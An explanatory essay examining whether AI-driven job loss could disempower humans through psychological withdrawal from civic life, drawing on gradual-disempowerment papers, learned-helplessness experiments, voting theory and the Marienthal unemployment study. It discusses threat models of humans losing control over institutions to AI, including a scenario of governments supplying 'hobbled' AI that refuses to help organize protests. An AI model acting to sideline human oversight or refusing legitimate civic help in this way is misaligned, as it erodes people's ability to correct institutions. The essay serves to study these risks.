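# Psychological withdrawal after job loss as a route to gradual human disempowerment

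## What the claim says and what it needs to be true

Gradual disempowerment is a slow, possibly permanent loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in them. AI safety researchers use the term to distinguish this from the more familiar scenario of a sudden machine takeover. In most accounts, it happens through institutions, as companies and governments stop needing people and so have less reason to serve them.

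Another version of the argument concerns how people react to losing work. If AI takes over most paid work, people who lose their jobs may lose hope, confidence and a sense of purpose as well as their wages. They may then stop voting, leave unions and associations, and no longer contact officials or protest. The institutions and AI systems that govern them would run with less supervision, although nobody had forced people to stop taking part. Psychological withdrawal here means giving up effort and involvement because they seem useless or because one feels that one no longer counts.

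This is a causal claim, and parts of it can be checked because recessions, imports and earlier machines have put large numbers of people out of work before. Other parts concern an unprecedented world in which most adults have no job to go back to.

### The argument about institutions

The standard statement of gradual disempowerment is *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which first circulated in January 2025. It begins with two reasons why large institutions serve human interests. The first is that people have explicit control over them, because they can vote governments out and buy from other firms. The second is that institutions depend on people. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a firm needs staff, so both have reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content, even on matters that never come to a vote.

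AI could weaken both this dependence and explicit control. Once machines do the work and the thinking more cheaply than people, the dependence disappears, much as some political scientists think oil revenue frees a government from depending on its taxpayers. Explicit control weakens too, because people without wages have less to spend and because economic power brings influence over politics and culture. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, though critics dispute how likely that is.

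David Duvenaud, one of the co-authors, explained the mechanism in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, released in January 2026. He argued that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. Competition would push institutions to replace people with machines. A hospital that let a human operate when a better machine was available would look reckless, and a country that kept people in important decisions would fall behind one that did not. All of this could happen even if AI systems faithfully followed their operators' instructions.

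The mechanism does not depend on how people feel. The incentives would shift even if citizens stayed hopeful and voted at every election. Duvenaud, a co-author of the theory, expects many of the jobless to become more politically active. If a basic income from the state is their only income, they can get ahead only by pressing the government for a larger share, so they become "full-time activists". Politics then becomes unstable, which gives governments a reason to take political power away from citizens. Passive citizens come up in the interview only as the easy case for the state, because they leave everything alone. The withdrawal claim therefore predicts the opposite of the behaviour Duvenaud expects, though both predictions end in disempowerment.

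Several later accounts also describe people losing control without first falling into despair. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), displaced workers lose their autonomy because, without viable jobs, they cannot afford what they need to survive. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes firms and armies coming to rely on automated management, and people forgetting how to take command again. In Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), people keep their votes and formal authority while decisions move to automated processes. Institutions come to treat human deliberation as a harmful delay and delegate more, human capacity declines from disuse, and eventually nobody is able to contest anything.

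### Earlier versions of the psychological claim

The closest concept in the AI risk literature is "enfeeblement". Andrew Critch and David Krueger used the word in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) for people becoming physically or mentally weaker because of help or interference from AI, and distinguished it from the economic displacement of humans. They worried that people whose judgement had declined might mismanage dangerous technologies inherited from earlier generations. They proposed tracking attention span, numeracy, literacy and similar measures to detect any decline.

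Hendrycks and Mazeika tied enfeeblement to job loss in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). In their account, organizations cede control to AI to keep pace, people become economically irrelevant, displaced workers struggle to re-enter automated industries, and few people have any incentive to acquire knowledge or skills. Humanity then has less control over its future. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks and co-authors, repeats the argument and adds that providing for the unemployed would not prevent enfeeblement. It describes a "gradual slide into dependence" that could happen without a coup.

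The enfeeblement story starts and ends in the same way as the withdrawal claim, but the middle is different. People stop learning because they no longer benefit from it, which is a sensible response, and they may feel perfectly well. They end up unable to supervise a complex society, whereas demoralized people still could but have stopped trying. Schooling might therefore help with enfeeblement but do little for demoralization.

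The philosopher John Danaher's *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, first published online in 2017, comes closer to addressing motivation. In his terms, a moral agent can take responsibility for what it does. A moral patient is owed duties and receives benefits from others, but does not set and pursue moral goals of its own. Danaher argues that automation will reduce the "ability and willingness" of humans to act as agents and make them more like moral patients. Work is one place where people exercise agency, by meeting others' needs, supporting a family and developing virtues. A basic income replaces the money but not these ways of exercising agency, so Danaher calls it, in some ways, "agency-denying".

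People freed from work could put their energy into politics or private life, and Danaher grants that many jobs are miserable and that losing them might increase a person's agency. The argument therefore also needs people to lose agency in government, where officials who cannot follow an algorithm's reasoning approve its recommendations without scrutiny, and in private life, where digital assistants take over the decisions through which people would have built up perseverance and judgement. Berman Chan objected in a 2020 reply, *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity*, that Danaher still had to show that people will largely succumb to the temptation to over-rely on AI. The same objection applies to the withdrawal claim, because it is hard to say how many people would give up.

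More recent writing emphasizes the feelings but gives different causes for them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) predicts "widespread feelings of powerlessness" and attributes them to automated decisions on hiring, loans and medical care that people can neither understand nor appeal. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) warns of "mass demoralization" among people who still have jobs, because the tasks most exposed to AI tend to be those that workers associate with joy and agency. If that is right, demoralization could spread well beyond people who lose their jobs, and counting lost jobs would understate it.

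The most direct prediction of civic withdrawal comes from a commentary in Small Wars Journal, *The Grievance Economy* (2026). It cites layoffs that employers attributed to AI, including nearly 40 per cent of the workforce at the payments company Block, and predicts that despondency will turn into a conviction that the system is rigged, followed by "withdrawal from civic participation". It presents China's "lying flat" movement, made up of young people who stopped striving, as a preview. But it also predicts radicalization and people taking justice into their own hands, and it does not specify which reaction would be more common, or in whom, as one would need to know to assess the claim.

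Expert opinion adds little on that point. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) invited more than 4,000 experts to comment on AI and human resilience for what it describes as a non-scientific canvass with a nonrandom sample. Thomas Laudal, quoted in the Center's *The Essays–Chapter 5*, thinks "Humans will give up" if AI substitutes for their contributions in all areas of life. Contributors to another chapter of *The Essays* fear that people will happily hand over control because it makes life easier. A contented population that had stopped paying attention would supervise its government no better than a despairing one, but job loss would not have caused its inattention.

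### The claim as five links

Taken apart, the withdrawal claim has five links, and each needs something different to be true.

1. **AI displaces workers.** Displacement means losing a job because the work has gone, and not through one's own conduct. The claim needs it on a very large scale and for a long time. A year of upheaval after which most people find other work would not be enough.
2. **Displacement demoralizes.** People must lose hope, confidence and purpose, and the loss must persist even where the state replaces their income. There is a real difficulty here in arguing from past unemployment. Somebody who loses a job while the neighbours keep theirs may feel singled out. If most of the street is out of work, the shame may be smaller, or the hopelessness greater.
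3. **Demoralized people withdraw.** They must reduce their civic participation: voting, joining associations and unions, volunteering, contacting officials, protesting. Psychologists have studied passivity of this kind in the laboratory as learned helplessness. The rival outcome is mobilization, in which hardship makes people more active in politics.
4. **Withdrawal weakens oversight.** Oversight capacity is a society's ability to notice what its institutions and AI systems do, to judge it and to change it. A good deal depends on who withdraws. Someone who voted every four years and did nothing else takes less monitoring away than a union organizer or a regular at council meetings, and courts, auditors and journalists carry on with much of the work in any case.
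5. **The loss becomes hard to reverse.** Otherwise the result is a bad period for democracy, which is serious but is not disempowerment in the permanent sense.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets a useful standard for chains like this one. Each step needs its own argument, and evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway. For example, good evidence that unemployment makes people miserable supports the step from displacement to demoralization, but doesn't show whether miserable people stop voting.

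The share of people affected also shrinks at each step in the chain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all adults lose their work for good, a quarter of those become seriously demoralized, and half of the demoralized drop out of civic life. About 6 per cent of adults have then withdrawn by this route (0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.0625). This calculation can underestimate the total, because withdrawal may spread from the jobless to friends and relatives who still have work, and weaker oversight may allow policies that displace and demoralize more people. A writer who relies on these effects should provide evidence that they occur.

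If one of the links is weak, that would count against this route to disempowerment, but it would not affect the argument from institutional incentives.

### Influence lost and influence unused

A citizen who doesn't vote may have lost influence, because their vote would no longer affect what the government does, or may still have influence and not use it. Turnout figures don't show which is the case. Danaher similarly distinguishes having a capacity from exercising it, and compares moral agency to a muscle that wastes away without exercise.

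The withdrawal claim has to explain how people who stop using their influence come to lose it. This could plausibly happen in a few ways. Skills and organizations may decay, as when a union branch closes and the union loses the people who knew how to run a campaign. Other groups may take the place of those who withdraw, and parties may stop writing policies for people who do not vote. Those in power may also change the rules while few people are watching. None of these is automatic, and some take decades.

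The claim also requires that people give up while taking part would still have made a difference. If AI has already made elections ineffective, people who stop voting are right that their votes don't matter, and their withdrawal is a result of disempowerment rather than its cause.

Coercion and poverty can also reduce participation without demoralizing anyone. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud suggests that governments may allow civilians only "hobbled" AI systems, which would refuse to help organize an effective protest. Inactivity under those conditions would be weak evidence of demoralization. Similarly, a worker who loses a job may move house and drop off the electoral register, or cancel a union subscription to save money, without becoming less hopeful. To show that demoralization explains lower participation after job loss, a study would have to measure mood or political efficacy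 (the belief that one can understand politics and that taking part makes a difference) and show that it changed before participation did.

One practical test of whether people have lost their influence or only stopped using it is whether they can use it again when the obstacle to taking part is removed or the stakes rise, for example by voting in an election that matters to them. If they have lost it, taking part again will not restore it.

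### Low influence now and permanent loss

Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent human disempowerment as the loss of both humanity's meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilization and the realistic means of restoring it. People might be alive and even prosperous in such a world. Heavy delegation to AI does not meet the definition by itself, because humans may still hold effective decision rights, be able to replace the systems, and have institutions that can revise the arrangement. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of how people use chatbots, similarly distinguishes "situational" disempowerment in such use from the more permanent and structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

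By this standard, low turnout among the unemployed is far from the end point, even if it lasts for years. People who have dropped out can come back, and groups with almost no influence have won it before, often by withholding labour that employers and states needed. Full automation would remove that option, which is the best reason to think recovery might be harder next time. However, this reason comes from the argument about dependence rather than from psychology.

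A temporary withdrawal could also do lasting damage if it came at the wrong time. Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is a gradual weakening of people's connection to the state, followed by something fast, such as a coup. If so, the population would only need to be inattentive during the few years in which a government automated its army or rewrote its constitution, rather than permanently demoralized. That makes the claim's conditions easier to meet, but it also requires the withdrawal to coincide with those years and someone to be ready to exploit it.

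### Reading the numbers

Studies of participation can report the same effect in percentage points or as a percentage. If turnout falls from 60 per cent to 54 per cent, it has fallen by 6 percentage points, or by 10 per cent, since one in ten voters has stopped voting. Confusing the two can make an effect look far larger or smaller than it is. A fall in turnout among displaced workers also produces a smaller fall in national turnout, because they are only part of the electorate. If they make up 30 per cent of it, their turnout drops by 5 points and other people's turnout stays the same, national turnout drops by 1.5 points.

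Psychological scales have no natural unit, so researchers often express changes in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores spread around the average. If scores follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.2 standard deviations takes a person from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. A fall of 0.5 takes the same person to about the 31st, and most people would notice a change of that size in a friend.

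Even before they lose their jobs, the unemployed have on average less schooling and poorer health than other people, and people with these disadvantages vote less whether or not they have work. Suppose a survey finds that 75 per cent of the employed and 60 per cent of the unemployed voted, a gap of 15 points. If 63 per cent of the unemployed group voted when they still had jobs, their turnout fell by 3 points. If turnout among those who kept their jobs fell by 1 point over the same years, from 76 to 75 per cent, then 2 of the 15 points can be attributed to job loss.

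Following the same person over time removes the influence of fixed differences between people, such as schooling or upbringing, but not of changes that coincide with the job loss. An illness or a divorce may make someone lose both their job and their interest in politics, and depression may come before a dismissal and help to cause it. Plant closures are useful to researchers because everyone at the site loses their job, whatever their state of mind. But workers may become discouraged while the closure is still a rumour, which makes the "before" measurement too low and the estimated effect too small.

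Estimates also have a margin of error. An estimated fall of 2 points, with a range from a 5-point fall to a 1-point rise, is compatible with no effect and with a fairly large one. When a small study reports "no significant effect", it often means only that the estimate was too imprecise to tell these apart. Averages can also hide opposite responses to job loss. If it drives some people out of politics and an equal number into it, the average change is zero even though both groups changed their behavior.

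## Theories and laboratory experiments on losing control

The withdrawal claim depends on an explanation of why losing a job would change how someone behaves as a citizen. Psychologists and political scientists have proposed several, which differ on whether a replacement income would solve much of the problem or very little of it. One predicts a period of protest before people give up.

### What people lose with a job

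The social psychologist Marie Jahoda, who had studied unemployment in the Austrian village of Marienthal in the 1930s, argued in 1982 that a job has latent benefits besides pay. Soral, Bukowski and colleagues (2024), in *Prolonged unemployment is associated with control loss*, list them as structured time, social contacts, a collective purpose, status and activity. Few people take a job for these benefits, but workers get them by turning up. Since a basic income would replace only the pay, Jahoda's theory predicts distress even among displaced workers who are financially comfortable.

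Its implications for politics are less clear. Someone who misses company and a purpose might find both in a union or an election campaign, in which case job loss would increase civic participation.

In the 1990s, the political scientists Sidney Verba, Kay Schlozman and Henry Brady argued in their resource theory that taking part in politics requires time, money and civic skills, meaning the ability to communicate and organize. People practise these skills at work, in church and in associations when they write letters, chair meetings or give presentations. Colleagues also ask one another to sign petitions and come to meetings. Losing a job gives people more time, but it leaves them with less money, fewer chances to practise these skills and no colleagues to ask them to take part.

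People can lose skills they used at work, such as running meetings, without despairing. The loss should be slow, since a shop steward who has run meetings for twenty years will not forget how in six months. It should be greater for an office manager than for a warehouse picker whose job never involved a meeting. The effect should be greatest among young people who never enter a workplace and so never learn these skills. This process is closer to what the AI risk literature calls "enfeeblement" than to demoralization.

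### The calculus of voting

Another approach starts from what people expect to gain by voting. William Riker and Peter Ordeshook expressed it as a formula in 1968:

R = pB − C + D

R is the reward from voting, and a person votes if R is above zero. p is the chance that one vote decides the election. B is how much better the voter thinks the preferred result would be than the alternative. C is the time and effort voting takes, and D is what the voter gets from the act itself, such as the satisfaction of doing a duty.

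In an invented example, a laid-off machinist lives in a region of 500,000 people. She thinks one party's plan for new jobs is worth $200 to each inhabitant, and she cares about the others' gains as much as her own, so B is $100 million. Her chance of deciding the election is 1 in 10 million, so pB is $10. She values the time and trouble of voting at $12 and doing her duty at $5, so R = 10 − 12 + 5 = 3, and she votes. Later she concludes that no government can do much about work that machines do more cheaply, and she cuts her estimate of the plan's worth to $20 per person. This lowers pB to $1 and R to −6, so she stays at home.

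If she counted only her own $200, pB would be a tiny fraction of a cent both before and after she lost faith in government, so losing it would not change whether she voted. Believing that government can do nothing therefore lowers turnout mainly among people who vote for the sake of others or overestimate the power of one vote.

The other terms can change too. If she feels that she no longer counts, D may fall from $5 to zero, which would be enough to keep her at home even with her original B. Free time may lower C. B may rise if she now lives on state benefits that one party wants to cut, which is why Duvenaud expects the jobless to become activists. The formula is compatible with both withdrawal and mobilization, so researchers have to measure the terms to find out which applies. It also has no term for mood, so a cheerful person who regards automation as inevitable has the same low B as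 a despairing one.

### The experiments with dogs

Learned helplessness is the theory that fits the withdrawal claim most closely. It describes passivity that follows uncontrollable bad events and persists when control becomes possible. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) recount in *From helplessness to controllability* how the research began by accident at the University of Pennsylvania in the 1960s. Graduate students had given dogs a series of shocks paired with a tone. They found that most of these dogs later failed to learn to escape shocks by jumping over a low hurdle, which other dogs learned easily.

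Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, tested whether dogs failed to escape shocks because they had been shocked before or because they had been unable to stop those earlier shocks. They used three groups of eight dogs. The first group hung in harnesses and received 64 shocks, each of which a dog could end by pressing a panel with its head. The second group received shocks of the same average length, but their panels did nothing. The third group received no shocks at this stage. A day later, each dog went into a box divided by a shoulder-high barrier. When the lights dimmed, the dog had ten seconds to jump across before a shock came through the floor. If the shock had already started, jumping across ended it.

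Six of the eight dogs whose panels had done nothing failed to escape on at least nine of the ten trials. None of the dogs that had been able to stop the shocks failed that often, and only one of the eight unshocked dogs did. The first two groups had received the same amount of shock, so the difference between them came from whether they could control it.

In this research, an animal or a person has control over an outcome if some action makes it more or less likely. If a jobseeker has a 10 per cent chance of an interview next month whether they send twenty applications or none, applying gives them no control. If nothing else they could try would change that chance either, the outcome is uncontrollable. Seligman and Maier proposed that the dogs had learned that the shocks were uncontrollable, expected the same in the new box, and so had no reason to try.

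Some of the helpless dogs occasionally jumped the barrier and ended the shock, but on later trials they went back to sitting still. When Seligman and Maier tested the six worst dogs again a week later, five failed on every trial. But an earlier experiment had found no helplessness in dogs first tested 48 hours after the shocks. The effect may have lasted a week only because the dogs had already failed once in the same box.

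Experience of control both protected dogs from helplessness and relieved it. In a second experiment, dogs first learned to escape shocks in the box, then received inescapable shocks in the harness, and still escaped normally afterwards. While in the harness, they also pressed the useless panels more often than inexperienced dogs did. Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968), in *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, relieved the passivity by repeatedly forcing helpless dogs to make the movement that ended the shock.

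This complicates the test of whether people have lost their influence or only stopped using it. Citizens who had learned to be helpless might ignore an important election even if their votes still counted, just as the dogs stayed put when they could escape. People may still have influence even if they don't start participating again when an obstacle disappears, because they may first need to see their own actions work several times.

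### The experiments with people

*Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness* (Hiroto, 1974) repeated the design with 96 psychology students and a loud tone instead of shocks. One group could stop the tone with a button, a second had a button that did nothing, and a third skipped this stage. All three groups then used a box with a sliding knob, which stopped the tone if they moved it to the correct side. Students whose button had done nothing failed to stop the tone on more than half of the 18 trials, compared with 13 per cent for those whose button had worked and 11 per cent for those who had skipped the first stage.

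The effect was weaker than in dogs, since only about a third of the students with the useless button never learned the new task. The comparison was also looser because Hiroto did not match the length of the noise between groups. Students with the useless button heard five seconds of it each time, while those with a working button heard 1.4 seconds on average, although both groups rated it equally unpleasant.

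Hiroto also told half the students that stopping the tone depended on their skill, and the other half that it was a guessing game. The knob worked the same way for everyone, but students who believed they were guessing reacted more slowly and were less likely to act on the warning light before the tone began. They did not fail to stop the tone more often. So a mistaken belief about control reduced effort but did not produce the full effect. This is the closest the early experiments came to testing political efficacy, which is also a belief that can be wrong.

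The withdrawal claim requires helplessness to spread from one part of life to another, from work to voting. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found that it could spread between different kinds of task. Students who had faced unsolvable problems later failed to escape noise, and students who had faced inescapable noise later failed to solve anagrams. Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1978), in *Learned Helplessness in Humans*, describe an experiment by Roth and Kubal in which students failed at a task and then walked to what they thought was an unrelated study in the same building. Those told that the first task predicted college grades did worse in the second study than those told it was just an experiment in learning. Helplessness seems to spread further when the failure concerns something important, as losing a livelihood does.

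Elections differ from these tasks because one vote almost never changes who wins, while the second stage of the experiments always offers an action that works for the person who takes it. By the laboratory definition, then, no voter has any real control over the result, with or without a job. In many countries most adults vote anyway, perhaps out of duty or a sense of acting together with others. The experiments have no counterpart to these motives, since each student works alone and cannot organize the other students or complain to a newspaper about the noise. The experiments show that people can give up on a task they could solve alone, but applying that finding to collective action is a guess.

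### How people explain their failures

The early theory did not explain why one person gives up on everything after a setback and another gives up only on the task at hand. Abramson and colleagues gave the example of an accountant who loses his job. He may stop looking for work but remain a good father who enjoys parties, or he may also neglect his children and avoid his friends. They proposed that the outcome depends on how he explains the loss.

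Explanations vary in three ways. An internal explanation puts the cause in oneself, in the sense that other people in the same position would have succeeded, while an external one implies that they would have failed too. A stable cause will still be there next year. A global cause affects many areas of life, and a specific one affects only the area where the failure happened. Internal explanations lower self-esteem, stable ones make passivity last, and global ones make it spread. Applied to job loss, the theory gives predictions like these:

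| What the worker thinks | Self-esteem | Passivity |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm not clever enough for any of the jobs that are left." | Falls | Lasting, in many areas of life |
| "I let my skills slip last year." | Falls | Brief, mostly about work |
| "Machines now translate better than any of us." | Unharmed | Lasting, but only about translation work |
| "People like us don't count any more." | Unharmed | Lasting, and may extend to politics |

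The withdrawal claim depends on something like the first or last of these becoming common. A widespread belief that AI has taken over a trade is not enough, because that explanation is specific to the trade.

Abramson and colleagues also distinguish universal helplessness, in which people think nobody in their position could succeed, from personal helplessness, in which they think only they have failed. Their theory predicts that universal helplessness involves less shame but just as much passivity. On this view, mass unemployment in an AI economy would hurt people's pride less than being the only person on their street without work, but it would still leave them inactive.

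The evidence for that prediction is mixed. In *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure* (1976), depressed students who had failed at unsolvable problems did much better afterwards if they blamed the problems rather than themselves. The paper concludes that failure harms later performance only when it lowers people's belief in their own competence, which would make universal helplessness fairly harmless. Abramson and colleagues cite the same experiment to argue nearly the opposite, because students who were not depressed did badly whichever explanation they adopted.

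Tennen and Eller gave students unsolvable problems, telling some that the problems were getting easier and others that they were getting harder. Students who thought the problems were getting easier did badly on a later task, while those who thought they were getting harder did better than usual. Workers who see that a machine has beaten everybody at their trade are more like the second group. If the result carried over to them, they would put extra effort into something else.

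In their 1978 paper, Abramson and colleagues also attribute passivity to a lack of control, but sadness to the expectation that bad things will happen. This distinction matters for a world with a basic income. Their example is someone who receives $1,000 a month from a trust fund regardless of what he does. He may become passive about the money, and slow to learn if it later depends on his actions, but he is not sad. Most of the experiments they cite on uncontrollable rewards found this kind of passivity, but one did not.

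This means people could withdraw without becoming demoralized, so the claim would not need that step. But the recipient in the example is passive about money, and may still care about schools or courts. Voters can also demand a larger payment, which the beneficiary of a trust fund cannot do.

### Passivity as the default

In 2016 Maier and Seligman reversed their theory. They had assumed that animals start out active and learn that action is useless. In the newer account, which Baratta and colleagues set out in detail, prolonged pain strongly activates brainstem cells that release serotonin, and this makes an animal passive and fearful without any learning. But the animal can learn that it has control. When it detects control, part of the prefrontal cortex inhibits the brainstem cells, preventing the passivity.

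The evidence comes mostly from male rats that could end shocks to the tail by turning a wheel. When experimenters switched off the relevant part of the cortex, the rats learned to turn the wheel just as quickly but later became as passive as rats with no control. When experimenters activated the same area during inescapable shocks, the rats later escaped normally when they could.

Early experience of control also protected rats into adulthood. Rats that had learned to stop shocks at 35 days old still resisted the effects of inescapable shock 56 days later. The passivity caused by inescapable shock lasted only two or three days. The experiments therefore provide no evidence that passivity lasts long after hardship ends, which the claim would need for scarring. They also don't show that people would recover from job loss in a week, because unemployment continues, whereas the shocks had stopped.

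If the newer account applies to people, those who had real control at work, such as an electrician who spent decades finding and fixing faults, may cope better than expected with losing their jobs, at least at first. The people most at risk would be those who never got a first job. Having been employed might not be enough, however. Rats were protected only when they learned to turn the wheel as a goal-directed action, by tracking what their movements caused, and not when they learned it as a habit. A job that consists of following instructions on a screen may therefore do little to protect workers, and AI could turn more jobs into that kind of work before it eliminates them.

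Having control did not protect female rats. They turned the wheel just as well as males did but relied on brain circuits for habits, and they gained protection only after a drug shifted them to the goal-directed system. Baratta and colleagues say that nobody knows whether the same happens in humans. That uncertainty is a good reason not to base predictions about workers on the rat results.

Not everyone accepts the reversal. The commentary *Is Learned Helplessness Learned* argues that the evidence is insufficient to deny that helplessness is learned, and Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025), in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, still describe it as learned. The two views differ on what would make people withdraw from politics. If helplessness is learned, people would have to try repeatedly and fail, for instance by voting for several governments that cannot bring jobs back. If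 passivity under hardship is the default, people could withdraw simply because they had never seen their own political actions succeed.

### Protest first, passivity later

People sometimes respond to a threatened loss of control with anger and extra effort instead of withdrawing. This response is called reactance, and the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed a theory of it in 1966. Abramson and colleagues acknowledged that participants in several helplessness experiments worked harder after uncontrollable events, an unintended result that resembles reactance. They suggested that people might be trying to reassert control after leaving the situation in which they felt helpless, and that the effect would fade with time.

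Camille Wortman and Brehm combined the two reactions in 1975. In their theory, people who still expect to be in control respond to a threat with more effort, but after enough failures they stop expecting control and give up, so the same person would first protest and then withdraw. Some laboratory work supports this. In a 1988 study by Mikulincer, cited by Soral and colleagues, performance improved after a short experience of lacking control but not after a long one.

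The pace of job loss would then affect how many people protest at once. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1 per cent of workers permanently lose their jobs every month, and that each protests for three months before giving up. After two years, 24 per cent of workers are unemployed: 3 per cent are protesting and 21 per cent have withdrawn. The number of protesters would have stayed level since the third month, while the number who had withdrawn kept growing. If all 24 per cent lost their jobs in the same month, the protest movement would be very large, but a government that waited three months might outlast it. The theory does not specify how long the protest stage lasts after a job loss, and a movement that won something early might never reach the withdrawal stage.

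### Tests on unemployed people

Baum, Fleming and Reddy (1986), in *Unemployment stress*, looked for the two stages by comparing employed people with people who had been out of work for different lengths of time. The unemployed had higher levels of stress hormones in their urine and did worse on behavioural tasks. Their behaviour and explanations of events fitted the two-stage theory, with reactance among people early in unemployment and helplessness among those who had been out of work longer. These measures are closer to Hiroto's knob task than to voting, and the study did not cover political activity.

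Soral and colleagues ran a much broader test in Poland. They surveyed 748 unemployed people, grouped by whether they had been out of work for up to three months, four to twelve months, or more than a year, along with 307 working people of similar age, sex, education and place of residence. They checked whether 30 measures rose or fell steadily from the working group to the long-term unemployed, or showed the early peak that a burst of reactance would produce.

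Most of the findings look like disengagement. The longer people had been unemployed, the less control they felt over their lives and the more they believed they could never change anything. They had fewer personal projects and thought less about the future. They were also less willing to sign a petition, join a boycott, demonstrate or strike, and the statistical evidence for that trend was strong.

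The survey showed little sign of a fighting stage. Even people who had been unemployed for less than a month were no more active than the employed. Irritation and similar emotions, which should rise if people are angry about lost control, did not change with the length of unemployment. The main exceptions were the desire for control and active ways of coping with stress, which dipped and then partly recovered among the long-term unemployed. The survey could have missed a small burst of early activity, because its smaller groups were only large enough to reliably detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations or more.

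One result does not fit the withdrawal claim well. People's sense of having lost political control did not change with the length of unemployment, and the data favoured "no trend" over a trend by about twelve to one. Yet they became less willing to protest. This suggests a general loss of drive, or fatalism about their own lives, more than a judgement about government. In Riker and Ordeshook's formula, their B may have stayed the same while the effort of doing anything grew.

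The long-term unemployed still cared about politics. They blamed governments and corporations more for unemployment, expressed more prejudice against Jews and Ukrainians, and agreed more with anti-democratic statements, such as that the army should rule the country. People with these views may not vote, or they may vote for a candidate who shares them. Soral and colleagues asked what people were willing to do but did not record whether they voted or protested. They also note that the results might differ in a period of high unemployment, which is the relevant situation for job loss from AI.

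Both studies compared different people at one point in time, which can make it look as if people changed when they did not. For example, 50 energetic and 50 passive people might lose their jobs on the same day, without any of them ever changing. If 40 of the energetic people and 20 of the passive ones found work within a year, 10 energetic and 30 passive people would still be unemployed. The passive share would have risen from 50 to 75 per cent, and a survey could wrongly suggest that unemployment makes people give up. The same process can hide an early burst of effort, because the people who tried hardest and found a job within weeks would already be in the working group when the researchers arrived.

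## Studies of daily life, health and social ties after job loss

Jahoda's theory of what a job provides goes back to fieldwork in Marienthal, a village near Vienna built around a textile factory. The factory closed in 1929, and most families lost their wages. Marienthal is still the best-known evidence that people who lose their work also withdraw from public life. Later researchers have followed thousands of people from before they lost a job until years afterwards, and many of their findings are less bleak.

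### A village without its factory

Otto Bauer, the leader of Austria's Social Democrats, suggested the study. According to Marcus in *Austria*, it was meant to settle a debate about whether long unemployment made workers apathetic or revolutionary. Ten psychologists from a Vienna research institute spent about 120 working days in the village between late 1931 and May 1932.

In *Marienthal*, first published in German in 1933, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel explain that nobody on the team was to be a mere observer, so the researchers handed out clothes, taught dressmaking, held free medical consultations and worked in the local political groups while taking notes. They kept a file on each of the 478 families, recorded 62 life histories and asked 80 people to write down how they had spent a day. They also copied the records of the library, the clubs and the cooperative shop, which gave them figures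 from before the factory closed. *Marienthal* calls the community "totally unemployed", but this was an exaggeration. According to *The Marienthal Study*, by the Archives for the History of Sociology in Austria, about half of the workers were unemployed and three-quarters of families were affected.

The team sorted families into four groups by attitude. Income in the table is per "consumer unit", in which a child counts for less than an adult.

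| Attitude | How the family lived | Share of 100 needy families | Estimated share of village | Monthly income (schillings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken | Orderly home, plans for the future, still looking for work | 16% | 23% | 34 |
| Resigned | Orderly home, no plans or hopes, fairly content | 48% | 70% | 30 |
| In despair | Orderly home, deep depression, no further efforts | 11% | 2% | 25 |
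| Apathetic | Neglected home and children, indifference | 25% | 5% | 19 |

The researchers classified in detail only the 100 families that local people had pointed out as most in need of help. Once they knew the rest of the village, they judged that these 100 included every family in the two worst groups, which together held 36 of the village's 478 families, or about 7 per cent. They assumed that the other families split between unbroken and resigned in the same ratio as among the needy, one to three. This probably overstates resignation in the village, since the better-off families in the sample were more often unbroken.

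An early report, *An unemployed village* (Lazarsfeld, 1932), was much bleaker. It put 39 per cent of the population in the "broken" category, close to the share among the needy families.

The large resigned group matters most for the withdrawal claim. These families had stopped planning and hoping, but they kept house, looked after their children and had moments of enjoyment. If they are typical, people can give up on the future without being visibly miserable, and a survey that measured only distress would miss them.

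### Reading, clubs and time in Marienthal

The village had been a lively Social Democratic stronghold. Between 1927 and 1931 the party lost 33 per cent of its local members, the German nationalist athletic club 52 per cent and the glee club 62 per cent, even though all three had cut their fees for the unemployed to a nominal sum. Subscriptions to the party's demanding daily paper, the *Arbeiterzeitung*, fell by 60 per cent between 1927 and 1930. Cost does not seem to be the main reason, because the unemployed could get it for four groschen, while a lighter paper with the same politics cost ten and lost only 27 per cent of its subscribers. Library loans fell by 49 per cent from 1929 to 1931, although the library had abolished its charge and enlarged its stock.

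Some of these declines may have little to do with demoralization. The club and newspaper figures start two years before the closure, and most glee club members were office staff who moved away when the factory closed.

Organizations that offered practical benefits fared better. The cycling club arranged insurance for the bicycles that people rode to look for work, and its membership did not change. The Social Democratic cremation society, which spared families the cost of a funeral, grew by 19 per cent. So people could still join organizations when they saw a benefit. Voter turnout stayed between 92 and 94 per cent, but voting was compulsory, so turnout is a poor measure of their interest in politics.

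Villagers' denunciations to the authorities, mostly accusing neighbours of working while drawing benefits, rose from 9 in 1928–29 to 28 in 1930–31. Of those 28, 21 were unfounded. Jahoda and colleagues suspected that conflict had moved from politics to personal spite. The number of contacts with officials can therefore be a misleading measure of civic health.

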